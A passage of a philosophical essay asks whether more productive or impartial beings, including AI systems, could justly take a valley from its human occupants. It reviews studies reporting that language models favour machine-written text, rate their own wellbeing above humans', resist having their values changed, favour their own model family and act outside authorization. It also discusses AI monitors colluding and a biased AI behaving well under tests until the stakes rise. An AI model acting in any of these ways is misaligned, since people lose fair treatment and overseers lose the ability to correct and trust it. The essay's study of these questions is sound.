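Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies with a distinction he takes from Thomas Douglas. No improvement beyond a strong threshold makes a difference to moral status, while beyond a weak threshold moderate improvements make no difference but a large enough one might. A language school, for example, puts students of quite different abilities in the same intermediate class and still has an advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold wide enough to include every human being, then all persons we know of are equal and there may still be a status above them. As with Nozick's statuses 1 and 2, human equality fits either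 theory.

Buchanan found a higher status unconvincing without an account of what would qualify a being for it. Agar says that we should not expect such an account. If the higher status depends on a form of reasoning, then anyone who understood that reasoning could do it, if only haltingly, and would have the status himself. Superior newcomers to the valley could therefore never show the occupants why newcomers rank higher, because any occupant who followed the demonstration would have the same status. So a claim to the land based on this kind of status could not meet Scanlon's demand for a reason that one can give to the people who lose by it.

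Agar argues instead by induction. We already recognize three levels of moral status: rocks, which have none, sentient creatures such as sheep, and persons. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, so it would be surprising if the levels stopped at ours. He thinks we should defer to sincere beings who are much cleverer than we are, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.99 recurring equals 1. But a pupil who doubts the mathematicians can learn the proof, and the mathematicians gain nothing by convincing him, whereas the superior newcomers would gain a valley by convincing us. Three levels are also few to generalize from, and philosophers disagree about whether enhanced beings would rank above us. Jesse Gray argues that radically enhanced beings would rank below us.

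The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human. It might have far more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for happiness or for reasoning. But we don't give moody people more weight for feeling more joy and misery, so perhaps everyone above some good-enough level is equal. To outrank us, the being would then need so much more that it differed in kind. Or, like a super-beneficiary, it might have only equal status but still get priority in practice because it has more at stake, just as utilitarians favour humans over mice.

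The being might instead have a capacity that we lack and cannot imagine, as a sea turtle cannot imagine cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel points out that anyone who thinks moral standing rests on several features has no clear reason to suppose that humans have all of them.

His remaining route does not require the being to be better than us in any way. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and merge again, and says there may be no fact about whether it counts as one person or a hundred. In the valley, how we count it could change who owes whom. The left-libertarians gave everyone an equal share in the value of the land, so the occupants owed the 4,000 newcomers 380,000 measures a year. If the newcomers were a single being that had split into 4,000 copies, and it counted once, it would owe the occupants about 99,000.

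### From superiority to taking

Schwitzgebel's routes lead to mattering more, which is different from being more capable or having a right to take. Arguments for superior beings often treat one of these as if it implied another. On Buchanan's view, a being could be enormously more capable than we are without mattering more, though its ability might still seem to give it some authority. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that adults have political institutions that exclude children and are too complex for some cognitively disabled people. Superenhanced beings might therefore think they are entitled to introduce institutions that exclude us. Williams's aliens could argue this way while agreeing that a human life matters as much as an alien one.

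But this authority does not include a right to take the land. A guardian may manage a farm a child has inherited, but the farm still belongs to the child, and the guardian must run it for the child's benefit. Occupants who understand the harvest figures have a stronger claim than a child to run their own farms, though this will not persuade a newcomer who thinks the difference between them and children is negligible.

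Mattering more morally does not justify the newcomers in taking the land either. If their welfare counts double, then for a utilitarian, paid expulsion does more good than sharing when L is below 4.11, compared with 2.06 between equals. But the doubling doesn't change Nozick's side constraint. Agar reports Jeff McMahan's view that higher status might make a being harder to sacrifice. It might be permissible to kill one innocent human to save some large number of others, but not to kill one superior being to save the same number. This would give the newcomers more protection than us without making it any easier to justify harming us.

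The newcomers therefore need a further claim, that the occupants were protected only because nobody ranked above them. Agar makes such a claim. He distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which a sacrifice prevents a disaster, from supreme opportunities, in which it brings a great benefit. Taking the valley is an opportunity, since the newcomers are not starving. Agar thinks opportunities do not justify sacrificing some persons for others. But we feed carrots to rabbits, and we perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for people. He infers that beings who ranked above us would probably be justified in using us for their benefit in the same way. He concludes that it would be wrong to create such beings, because once they existed we would have no complaint against what they did.

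Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that there might be beings above us, but objects to Agar's comparison with animals. Agar assumes that the superior beings never treat us wrongly, while people often mistreat animals, so the proper comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only as morality allows. We don't know how monkeys would fare in that world, because that depends on how much compensation people would have to give them. The same doubt applies to Agar's inference about what superior beings may do. If many of our experiments on monkeys are wrong, our performing them is poor evidence that a higher being may take whatever it can use better.

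## Whether AI systems meet the two conditions

Nozick and Williams could give their visitors whatever abilities and virtues the argument needed. With AI systems, researchers can partly measure whether they are more productive than people and whether they judge fairly, and they spent much of 2025 and 2026 doing so. Most of their evidence concerns large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write software. The same models can also work as "agents", which carry out long tasks in many steps.

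To meet the productivity condition, an AI would have to get more from the same land by a measure the occupants accept. Skill at tasks is only part of that. An AI might plan irrigation better than any farmer and still add little to the harvest if nobody digs the channels faster or the farmers can't agree on who gets the water.

### Writing software and releasing it

The best field evidence comes from software, because programmers leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not, and counted commits, the separate changes a developer saves to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40 percent. The total gain reached 140 percent with agents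 that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

The size of the gain therefore depends on how it is measured, as it did when Locke switched from measuring provisions to measuring prices. Someone who wants working software might accept the number of releases as a measure but has no reason to accept the number of commits. Total usage may be too strict, because people have limited time for apps, and a better app can replace a worse one without adding to the total.

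Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, the steps between writing code and releasing it that people still do and that hold up the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. In a standard production function with this elasticity, if the two kinds of effort start out counting equally, doubling AI effort raises output by 21 percent and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent. That is about the most that any amount of AI effort could add unless people did more too. An AI that farmed the valley under the same constraint would fall far short of ten to one. But the estimate is for software and for recent tools, and the constraint would loosen if later tools took over the steps that people now do.

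Other studies give different figures. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6 percent. Their figure may be so much smaller because it covers earlier tools and many light users.

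*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that gave its developers a "2x mandate" to produce more. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the share written by AI rose to about 90 percent. The AI-written requests changed about 56 percent more lines than the others, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the mandate. The tripling is measured against the company's own past, so other changes there may account for some of it.

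Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, cites another of the company's reports, in which dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning they put its proof into a form a computer can check. Both results are self-reported by a company that sells the models.

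No AI in this work ran an economy or a territory, let alone ran one better than its inhabitants. The field studies also measure output per developer, but a developer with an AI agent uses additional data centres and electricity. The better-use argument is about getting more from the same resources. An AI may eventually do that, but a threefold rise in pull requests is not evidence that it has.

### A taste for machine-written text

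An impartial judge would reach the same verdict if the parties changed places. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to recommend. Each choice was between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item, so only the presentation differed.

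Models might choose the machine-written version simply because it is better, so the researchers asked 13 research assistants to make similar choices without knowing who had written what. They call a preference biased only where models chose the machine-written version more often than people did.

| Who wrote the AI version | Item | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
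| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and vanishes for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only six assistants judged each set, so the human figures are rough. The models are also several generations old, and some tended to choose whichever description came first, in up to 73 percent of cases. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, which keeps this tendency from favouring either author but can hide part of a real preference.

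In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models were not told who wrote each text, so they may be responding to style rather than to the author's identity, and that some of the human writing may have been less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues replied in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that they had used the human judges to address the point about polish. They accepted that the cause may be style, but said that treating prose style as evidence about the product is still a mistake and has the same effect on people who write differently.

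Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favours its own prose. The paper compares how often a model chose its own text with the rate expected from that text's appeal to all the models and the model's general preference for machine-written text. Over 21,828 valid trials, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data show no clear favouritism towards a model's own text, though the test could not have detected an effect much below three points. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

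A shared taste is more like Locke valuing an Indian's hunting at English prices than like a newcomer favouring his own family. Locke did not need to favour any particular Englishman for his comparison to favour England. Similarly, a model with no loyalty to itself could judge a dispute between people and AI systems by a standard that suits the AI systems. Swapping the names of the parties would not expose this bias, because it depends on how each side presents its case.

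Models also make factual errors that favour AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries and checked the answers against official US records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 percent for AI jobs and by 3.5 percent for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI one, raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent, although AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more in the matched records. All 11 models erred in this direction. The researchers also asked for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and an AI option appeared in 75 percent of the models' lists, usually at the top. They don't count that as bias, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

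An appropriator who overestimated the newcomers' harvest by a few percent would still be right that they would grow more than the valley's occupants, because the ratio is ten to one. The error would matter more if the newcomers could grow only a little more than the occupants.

### Choosing between people and AI systems

The experiments described so far concern products and salaries. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how models weigh interests. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", repeating the questions and presenting each pair in both orders. They then assigned each outcome a number, its utility, with some random variation, so that the larger the gap between two utilities, the more reliably a model chooses the outcome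 with the higher one. These numbers predicted the choices of larger models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

To compare whose interests counted for more, the researchers varied the number of lives or healthy years at stake and fitted a logarithmic curve for each group, then used the curves to calculate exchange rates between groups. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Taken at face value, these results fail the impartiality condition. But the researchers never directly asked GPT-4o to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated the rate from the fitted curves, and on logarithmic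 curves a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio.

In the same work, the larger models were also more averse to outcomes that would give them coercive power, which is reassuring about whether they would take land by force. But they were more averse to having their values changed, which is less reassuring, because a judge who might be biased should be open to correction.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reran the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. This strongly suggests that much of the apparent ranking came from the question's format. However, the rerun did not cover the comparison between AI systems and people, and a judge who has to award the valley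 to somebody cannot give a neutral answer.

If a preference is the model's own and not a product of the question, it should also extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements from the earlier work, varying only the amount of whatever made the outcome desirable, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. Improving a version should never make a coherent chooser less likely to pick it. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41 percent of the comparisons, and in 59 percent when it could reason first. A smaller version of the model did better, at 74 percent with reasoning. The test is strict, since a single small dip in that likelihood counts as a failure. Even so, a judge with this fault might award the valley to newcomers who could grow a million measures but refuse it to them if they could grow 1.2 million.

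Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the consistent choices in seven models and then tested whether they affect anything else. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models, judging blind, picked the work with the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so the judges could detect better work. This weakens the idea that models have hidden goals they work towards. But deciding a land dispute involves making choices, and the models' preferences did appear in their choices.

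The most recent evidence comes from Cassel and colleagues, who tested how five models treat other agents in seven working situations. In one, a model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and another agent can't start its work unless the model gives up some places. Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for agents from their own family of models, while Grok 4.3 showed less for other Groks. Averaged over the situations, models treated their own family and other families differently by at most 13 percentage points. The researchers changed the other agent's model and its label together, and they do not know what causes the favouritism. Whatever the cause, a judge with this bias could give a different verdict if the parties changed places. When the other agent was a Claude, Claude admitted the bias in 10 percent of cases, denied it in 3 percent, and mostly did not mention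 the agent's identity.

This seems to conflict with Žatuchin's result, but the models in the older experiments saw no labels and could respond only to the prose. Cassel and colleagues also suggest innocent reasons for the favouritism, such as that a model may have better grounds to trust an agent that reasons as it does. They did not compare AI recipients with human ones, so their results don't show how a model would allocate places in a queue, or land in a valley, between AIs and humans.

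AI agents also acted outside their authorization in tests during 2026, which is a reason not to trust their judgment about when they may set a rule aside.

### Checking a better judge

None of this proves that an AI could not be impartial. Developers can train models differently, and people have these faults too. But even if someone built an AI that was fair and would use the valley better, the occupants and anyone they asked for help would still have to find that out, and they would be less able than the AI to judge such things. Hume worried that merit is hard to see, and an AI's merit could be harder to see than any human's, even if the AI did not overrate itself.

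Productivity is the easier condition to check. People can weigh a harvest without understanding how it was grown, just as a simple program can check a formal proof that no one could have found by hand. The newcomers could farm a trial field for ten years and let the occupants measure the crop. That would be evidence, though the result might not hold for the whole valley if, for example, the water ran short.

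Impartiality, unlike productivity, has no output to measure. A fair judge who thinks the occupants would soon recover from losing their home may recommend paid expulsion, and so may a biased judge who doesn't care whether they recover. To tell the two apart, the occupants would have to examine the reasoning. Experience with software suggests that people stop examining reasoning when there is too much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that at the company with the "2x mandate", the amount of work grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

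*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for the same pattern in open-source AI research and development projects at 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active accounts rather than from how reviewers generally treat AI-written work.

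The obvious remedy is to have one AI check another, but whether this works depends on how independent the checkers are. The valley example shows why reliable checks matter. Suppose the newcomers promise each occupant 200 measures a year to leave. Impartial newcomers will keep the promise, while biased ones will stop paying once the occupants have gone. If they share the land instead, the occupants can enforce the arrangement because they still hold half of it. Let L be the yearly welfare an occupant loses through removal itself. Expulsion does more good on average than sharing only if the chance that the newcomers are impartial is above 66 percent when L is 1.5, or above 97 percent when L is 2. So even a utilitarian who would accept expulsion by newcomers known to be fair needs to be very sure of their impartiality when the occupants have a lot to lose.

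Suppose that one claimant in ten is impartial, and that a test passes every impartial claimant but also one biased claimant in twenty. A claimant who passes has a 69 percent probability of being impartial, which is barely enough when L is 1.5 and far too little when L is 2. Passing a second, equally accurate test would raise the probability to 98 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. If the same biased claimants passed every such test, more tests would leave the probability at 69 percent.

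AI judges probably share many mistakes. The models in Laurito and colleagues' experiments all liked GPT-4's product descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. Several AI judges might therefore agree that the newcomers are fair because the judges share a bias. They might also cooperate. Cassel and colleagues point out that using one model to monitor another fails if the monitor sides with the other model, though they add that nobody has yet linked the regard they measured to such collusion.

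People could instead test an AI on small disputes whose right answers they know, and trust it with larger ones if it does well, roughly as they come to trust a human judge. This assumes that behaviour in small cases predicts behaviour in large ones. Ajavi and colleagues make that assumption explicit when they argue that nobody can trust an agent whose values are inconsistent from one choice to the next. Better training may fix the inconsistency. But a biased claimant who understood the purpose of the tests would have good reason to behave well until the valley was at stake, and the more capable he was, the harder it would be to tell him from a fair one.

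The occupants can reduce the risk by keeping the ability to correct a mistake. If they lease the newcomers a field, they can watch what happens and end the lease. If they are expelled and compensated, they depend on payments that the newcomers could stop in any year, and they no longer have farms to go back to.

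## What the three theories say about a more capable and fair AI

Suppose the checks convince the valley's occupants that an AI is fair and would get far more from their land than they do. Utilitarians, rights theorists and contractualists worked out their views for human beings, who all need roughly the same amount to live on and take years to raise a child. An AI might be cheap to run and able to copy itself in minutes, which would change some of the earlier verdicts.

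### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", beings that gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everybody to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds, their term for conscious computer programs, could really be like this. They find the word "monster" offensive, so they call beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare "super-beneficiaries". A super-beneficiary need not have a higher moral status than a human.

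Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which a digital mind might get more welfare than a human from the same resources. Some are speculative. For example, evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. If so, a designer might build a mind whose pleasures were as strong as our worst pains. Other ways are less speculative. Electronics run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It also needs no food or housing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an amount of energy that could keep either one human alive for a month or ten digital minds running for a year, a ratio of 120 to one.

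Suppose AI newcomers could burn the valley's grain for power at that ratio, so that a million measures would run 1.2 million digital minds for a year. If each mind is as well off as an occupant with 100 measures, it has a welfare of 4.6 on the logarithmic scale used earlier. The minds' total welfare is then about 5.5 million, compared with 4,605 for the thousand occupants. If the valley can't be shared, a utilitarian would leave the occupants alone only if L, an occupant's yearly loss from removal itself, exceeded about 5,500, compared with 5.70 when the newcomers were human.

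The utilitarian case for paying the occupants disappears too. Paying them did more good than not paying them only because the human newcomers already had plenty. An AI that can copy itself can always use more resources, since it can spend every extra measure on more minds. The 200 measures that would support one expelled occupant could run 240 digital minds, with a total welfare of about 1,100. So a utilitarian AI could give the occupants' grief its full weight and still pay them nothing.

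This calculation treats creating a happy mind as a benefit, which many people deny. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy and doesn't require us to create more happy people. On that view, nobody has a duty to create the 1.2 million minds, and there is a duty not to if creating them would harm existing people. However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of the view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The view also stops being an objection once the digital minds exist, because their happiness then counts too.

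### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to transfer everything to existing super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful", but they don't recommend this. They compare giving all resources to humans (A), giving all resources to super-beneficiaries (B), and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent (C). For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, (C) is about 99.99 percent as good as (B). They suggest that for ordinary humans (C) may be at least 90 percent as good as (A), because digital minds would create astronomical wealth.

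The first figure is right if welfare grows in proportion to resources, which is roughly true if extra resources support extra minds. The second depends on how soon people run out of uses for wealth. On the logarithmic scale, cutting someone's share to a ten-thousandth lowers his welfare by 9.2, however rich he was. So (C) would be 90 percent as good as (A) only if everyone's share under (A) was about 10^40 measures a year. If human welfare has a ceiling, a far smaller total would be enough.

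(C) leaves humans better off than they are now only if total resources grow more than ten-thousandfold. If resources grew a millionfold, humans would have a hundred times as much. But in the valley, 0.01 percent of the improved harvest is 100 measures, or a tenth of a measure for each occupant, and they would all starve. The compromise is an attractive way to divide wealth that nobody has yet, but it does not support taking what people already live on.

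Even a ten-thousandth would tempt a strict maximizer, because a ten-thousandth of an astronomical total could still run a great many more digital minds. He might accept (C) out of prudence, since it would have the higher expected value if trying for (B) carried more than one chance in ten thousand of leaving the super-beneficiaries with nothing. But that reason protects humans only while they have some chance of winning. Shulman and Bostrom recognize the difficulty of stopping one side from trampling the other later, when digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement.

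### Replacement without force

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once we can design artificial creatures that would live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. Most people think it wrong to harm future generations greatly for a small benefit to ourselves, even when our choice also determines who those future people will be. Shiller argues that if we accept this, it is hard to deny that we should greatly benefit future generations at a small cost to ourselves. One way to do that, he argues, is to make sure that they are artificial.

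Shiller's argument is close to the better-use argument, since he thinks that land, energy and raw materials would produce more welfare if they supported artificial creatures. But he rules out force and asks nobody to die early. Humans would have fewer children, or none, and the last of them would have their artificial successors for company. He adds that people may have a right to have natural children anyway, that small human communities could survive for the sake of diversity, and that a sceptic may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. If the valley's occupants were persuaded, they would leave their houses to the newcomers over several generations, without being dispossessed.

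The loss to existing people may not be small, though. Many parents want grandchildren, and a people may care a great deal whether anybody will speak its language in a hundred years. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. But racial bias leads people to disregard outsiders, while the occupants could want descendants without wishing the newcomers any harm. A utilitarian has to count the desire for descendants like any other, although with 120 digital minds for every human it will hardly affect the total.

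*The standard case for delaying AI* adds that AI differs from most other causes of human extinction because the AIs might go on to build a civilization of their own, so human extinction would not necessarily destroy all future value. Utilitarians who accept this have much less reason to fear extinction by AI than by, say, an asteroid.

Critics think this makes utilitarians dangerous in AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that a large fraction of people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, and calls their influence an insider threat. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It describes the 0.01 percent share as a terrarium for humans, and argues that if utilitarians had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and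 achieving nearly the greatest possible welfare, they would probably gamble with survival.

Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate, and the essay grants that perhaps none of the influential people it names would endorse extinction. But the last point is somewhat persuasive. If humans account for a ten-thousandth of the total value, a total utilitarian would not accept even a 0.02 percent risk of losing the rest to ensure human survival, though most of us would accept a much larger risk.

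Utilitarians can reply that an unwelcome implication doesn't refute a theory, since slave owners also disliked what impartiality implied. They can also favour human control, at least for now, because nobody knows whether AIs have welfare or whether an AI that took over would produce any. The essay rejects impartiality by appealing to what most people find appalling, but its alternative has unwelcome implications too. It recommends the theory that Hendrycks (2026) proposes in *Eigenism*, under which each individual should weight others' welfare by how closely connected they are to him. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that, by the theory's own illustrative figures, you should give your own welfare about 360 billion times as much weight as a foreign stranger's.

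Weighting welfare by connection would help the valley's occupants justify their refusal, but it would also help the newcomers. Human newcomers who gave extra weight to their own people's welfare could justify expelling the occupants for a trivial gain, and so could an AI with little in common with the occupants. Defenders of a theory that excuses humans from being impartial towards AIs have to explain why AIs should be impartial towards humans.

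### If the AI feels nothing

The utilitarian case for the AI depends on its having welfare, which neither productivity nor fair judgment implies. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median respondent gave a 90 percent probability that digital minds are possible in principle. We can't infer from this estimate whether a particular AI that can run a valley feels anything.

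If the AI feels nothing, it should count no benefit to itself when it judges impartially. The larger harvest would matter only for the people or animals who ate it. A utilitarian AI would then farm the valley for the occupants and for hungry people elsewhere. It would have little reason to expel anyone, though it might still have reason to manage the fields against the occupants' wishes.

Doubt about whether AIs have welfare protects the occupants less than certainty that they have none. If there is a 1 percent chance that the 1.2 million digital minds have the welfare described above, and otherwise they have none, their expected welfare is still about 55,000. L would have to be above 50 for the occupants' welfare to outweigh it. A utilitarian who wants to resist this conclusion has to make the probability of AI welfare very low, reject gambles on tiny probabilities, or argue that the minds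 might as easily be miserable as happy. The third reply is perhaps the best, since an equal chance of equally intense misery would cancel the expected gain.

### Human title and unclaimed stars

If rights are side constraints, no one may seize the valley from its occupants, not even an AI that could run 1.2 million digital minds there. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of this kind regard giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and giving away other people's as wrong.

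But humans own very little of what an AI could use. Taking unowned things violates Nozick's proviso only if it makes others worse off, and people do little with distant stars besides look at them. Even the Sun is mostly unused, because only about one part in two billion of its light reaches the Earth. An AI could collect nearly all the rest without reducing the sunlight on Earth. On Nozick's view it would then own the equipment and the energy, and would owe humans nothing. Cohen's objection to "first come, first served" now favours humans, who would have missed out on almost everything there is because a machine got to it first.

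Left-libertarians would give each human an equal share of natural resources, but if AIs also count as claimants, humanity's combined share depends on how many AIs there are. With 999 AIs for every human, that share is 0.1 percent, and with 9,999 it is 0.01 percent, Shulman and Bostrom's figure. Further copying would reduce it more.

Threshold views could justify cancelling human title to the Earth itself, but only if they count forgone gains as well as harm. An AI that can use the rest of the solar system is in no danger, but the gains from billions of new minds would seem to exceed almost any threshold. A defender of human title can answer that the AI would lose only the Earth by leaving it to humans, and that minds that never come to exist have no claim that anyone could override. The first answer is weaker if the AI needs the Earth's mines and factories to reach everything else, since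 each year of delay would then be a further loss.

Humans could also lose their position without anyone violating a right. At the ratio of 120 to one, a digital mind lives as well as an occupant on less than one measure of grain a year, while an occupant needs about 30 to survive. Shulman and Bostrom describe competition pushing wages down towards what machines need to run on, which may be too little for a human. In that case, someone with only his labour to sell would starve. Nozick's proviso would give him at most what he could have gathered if nobody had ever fenced the land, which was 5 measures a year in the earlier example.

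Landowners would do much better, because the newcomers would bid up the price of land. An occupant could sell his field for many times what it ever earned him, and his children might spend the money. Over a few generations, the AIs could acquire the whole valley through voluntary sales. Many people would regret this outcome, but Nozick could object only if there was force or fraud, or if the landless were worse off than his proviso allows.

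### Letting AIs own property

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want AIs to have property rights of their own, mainly for the sake of human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disempower or destroy the other whatever the other does. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would change little. They would give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. In a summary for LawAI, they point out that corporations and nation-states already have these rights.

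Suppose, for example, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks, 4 if it alone attacks, 1 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, though both would prefer peace to war. If trade gives each side another 0.1 for every year of peace, twenty years of peace is worth 5, more than the 4 from attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 rather than 0. Trade can therefore make peace stable between parties who trust each other, but it doesn't ensure that trust.

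*Beyond Control*, a summary of the article, explains that Salib and Goldstein don't rely on promises of peace alone because any slight change in the balance of power could give one side a reason to break its promise. Trade is supposed to be more stable because both sides keep gaining from it. But the AI could still have a reason to attack if it became strong enough to take everything easily. If attacking alone were worth 10 instead of 4, trade would have to continue for more than seventy years to make peace the better choice.

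Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, because each can specialize in what it is relatively good at. An AI may therefore do better by trading with humans than by ignoring them, but the principle doesn't show that trading is better for the AI than taking their land. The human newcomers gained from sharing the valley, but they gained almost three times as much from expelling the occupants without paying them. Salib discusses concerns about comparative advantage in an interview, AXRP's *44* (2025).

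AI property rights might also protect human property, since owners have a reason to want everyone to respect ownership. In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) argues that sparing humans would show other powerful agents that the AI is a reliable partner, which would help secure its own property. But the letter makes an exception for an AI that is "certain of [its] future hegemony", which is when humans would most need protection.

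Politicians may prevent this thought experiment from becoming real. AI Frontiers reports that several US states have moved to ban legal status for AI. If AIs do have a moral right to own things, such bans would put them in the position of peoples whose title to land colonizers refused to recognize. In that case, a rights theorist could not defend the bans merely by saying they make humans safer.

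### Copies as parties to a contract

Under contractualism, it seems we could owe a justification to an AI that can follow and answer arguments. But a party can object to a principle only if it has something to lose by it. An AI without welfare may still have aims, and contractualists are likely to disagree about whether frustrating those aims gives it grounds to object. Humans remain parties either way, so any principle that allows an AI, or the company that runs it, to take occupied land must still be justified to the occupants.

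Copying affects some contractualist tests much more than others. If there were 1.2 million digital minds, Harsanyi's chooser would have less than one chance in a thousand of being an occupant, so he would give the occupants' losses very little weight. Copying doesn't strengthen any individual's objection, so it matters to Scanlon's test only when opposing objections are equally strong. Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the worst-off, who may be digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies might routinely delete older minds and replace them with newer ones, so that most would have very short lives. If anyone who could exist for centuries has a strong claim not to be deleted after a week, the resources needed to satisfy such claims might have no limit.

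Ordinary fairness also causes problems if one party can multiply at will. Suppose the valley raises 100,000 measures in taxes and divides them equally among its residents. A thousand occupants would get 100 each. If 9,000 digital minds joined them, everyone would get 10, a third of what a human needs to live and about twelve times what a digital mind needs. The newcomers could also outvote the occupants nine to one on every question, including who owns the land.

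Shulman and Bostrom propose asking what rules we would accept if humans could copy themselves. They think we might make someone who did so share his single vote with his copies, and require parents to post a bond for children they could not support. If we would accept these rules for ourselves, they argue, we may apply similar rules to AIs. This seems a fair test, and an impartial AI should accept it. But it may be unfair to the copies. They never chose to be copies, and their lives may soon be as separate as those of human twins, who each get a vote.

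Copying and updating also make it unclear who is bound by an agreement. According to *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026), an AI's parameters or dispositions may survive modification, but that does not settle whether the result is the same party, and a large change need not mean that the original has ceased to exist. The paper bases the answer on which characteristics an arrangement treats as carrying forward. This matters for paid expulsion, where the occupants depend on the newcomers' payments for the rest of their lives. If a newcomer promises 200 measures a year and then becomes a thousand revised copies, each copy might deny having made the promise. The occupants would want the agreement to state in advance that it binds every copy and successor, just as a company still owes its debts after its directors change.

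### When there is plenty to share

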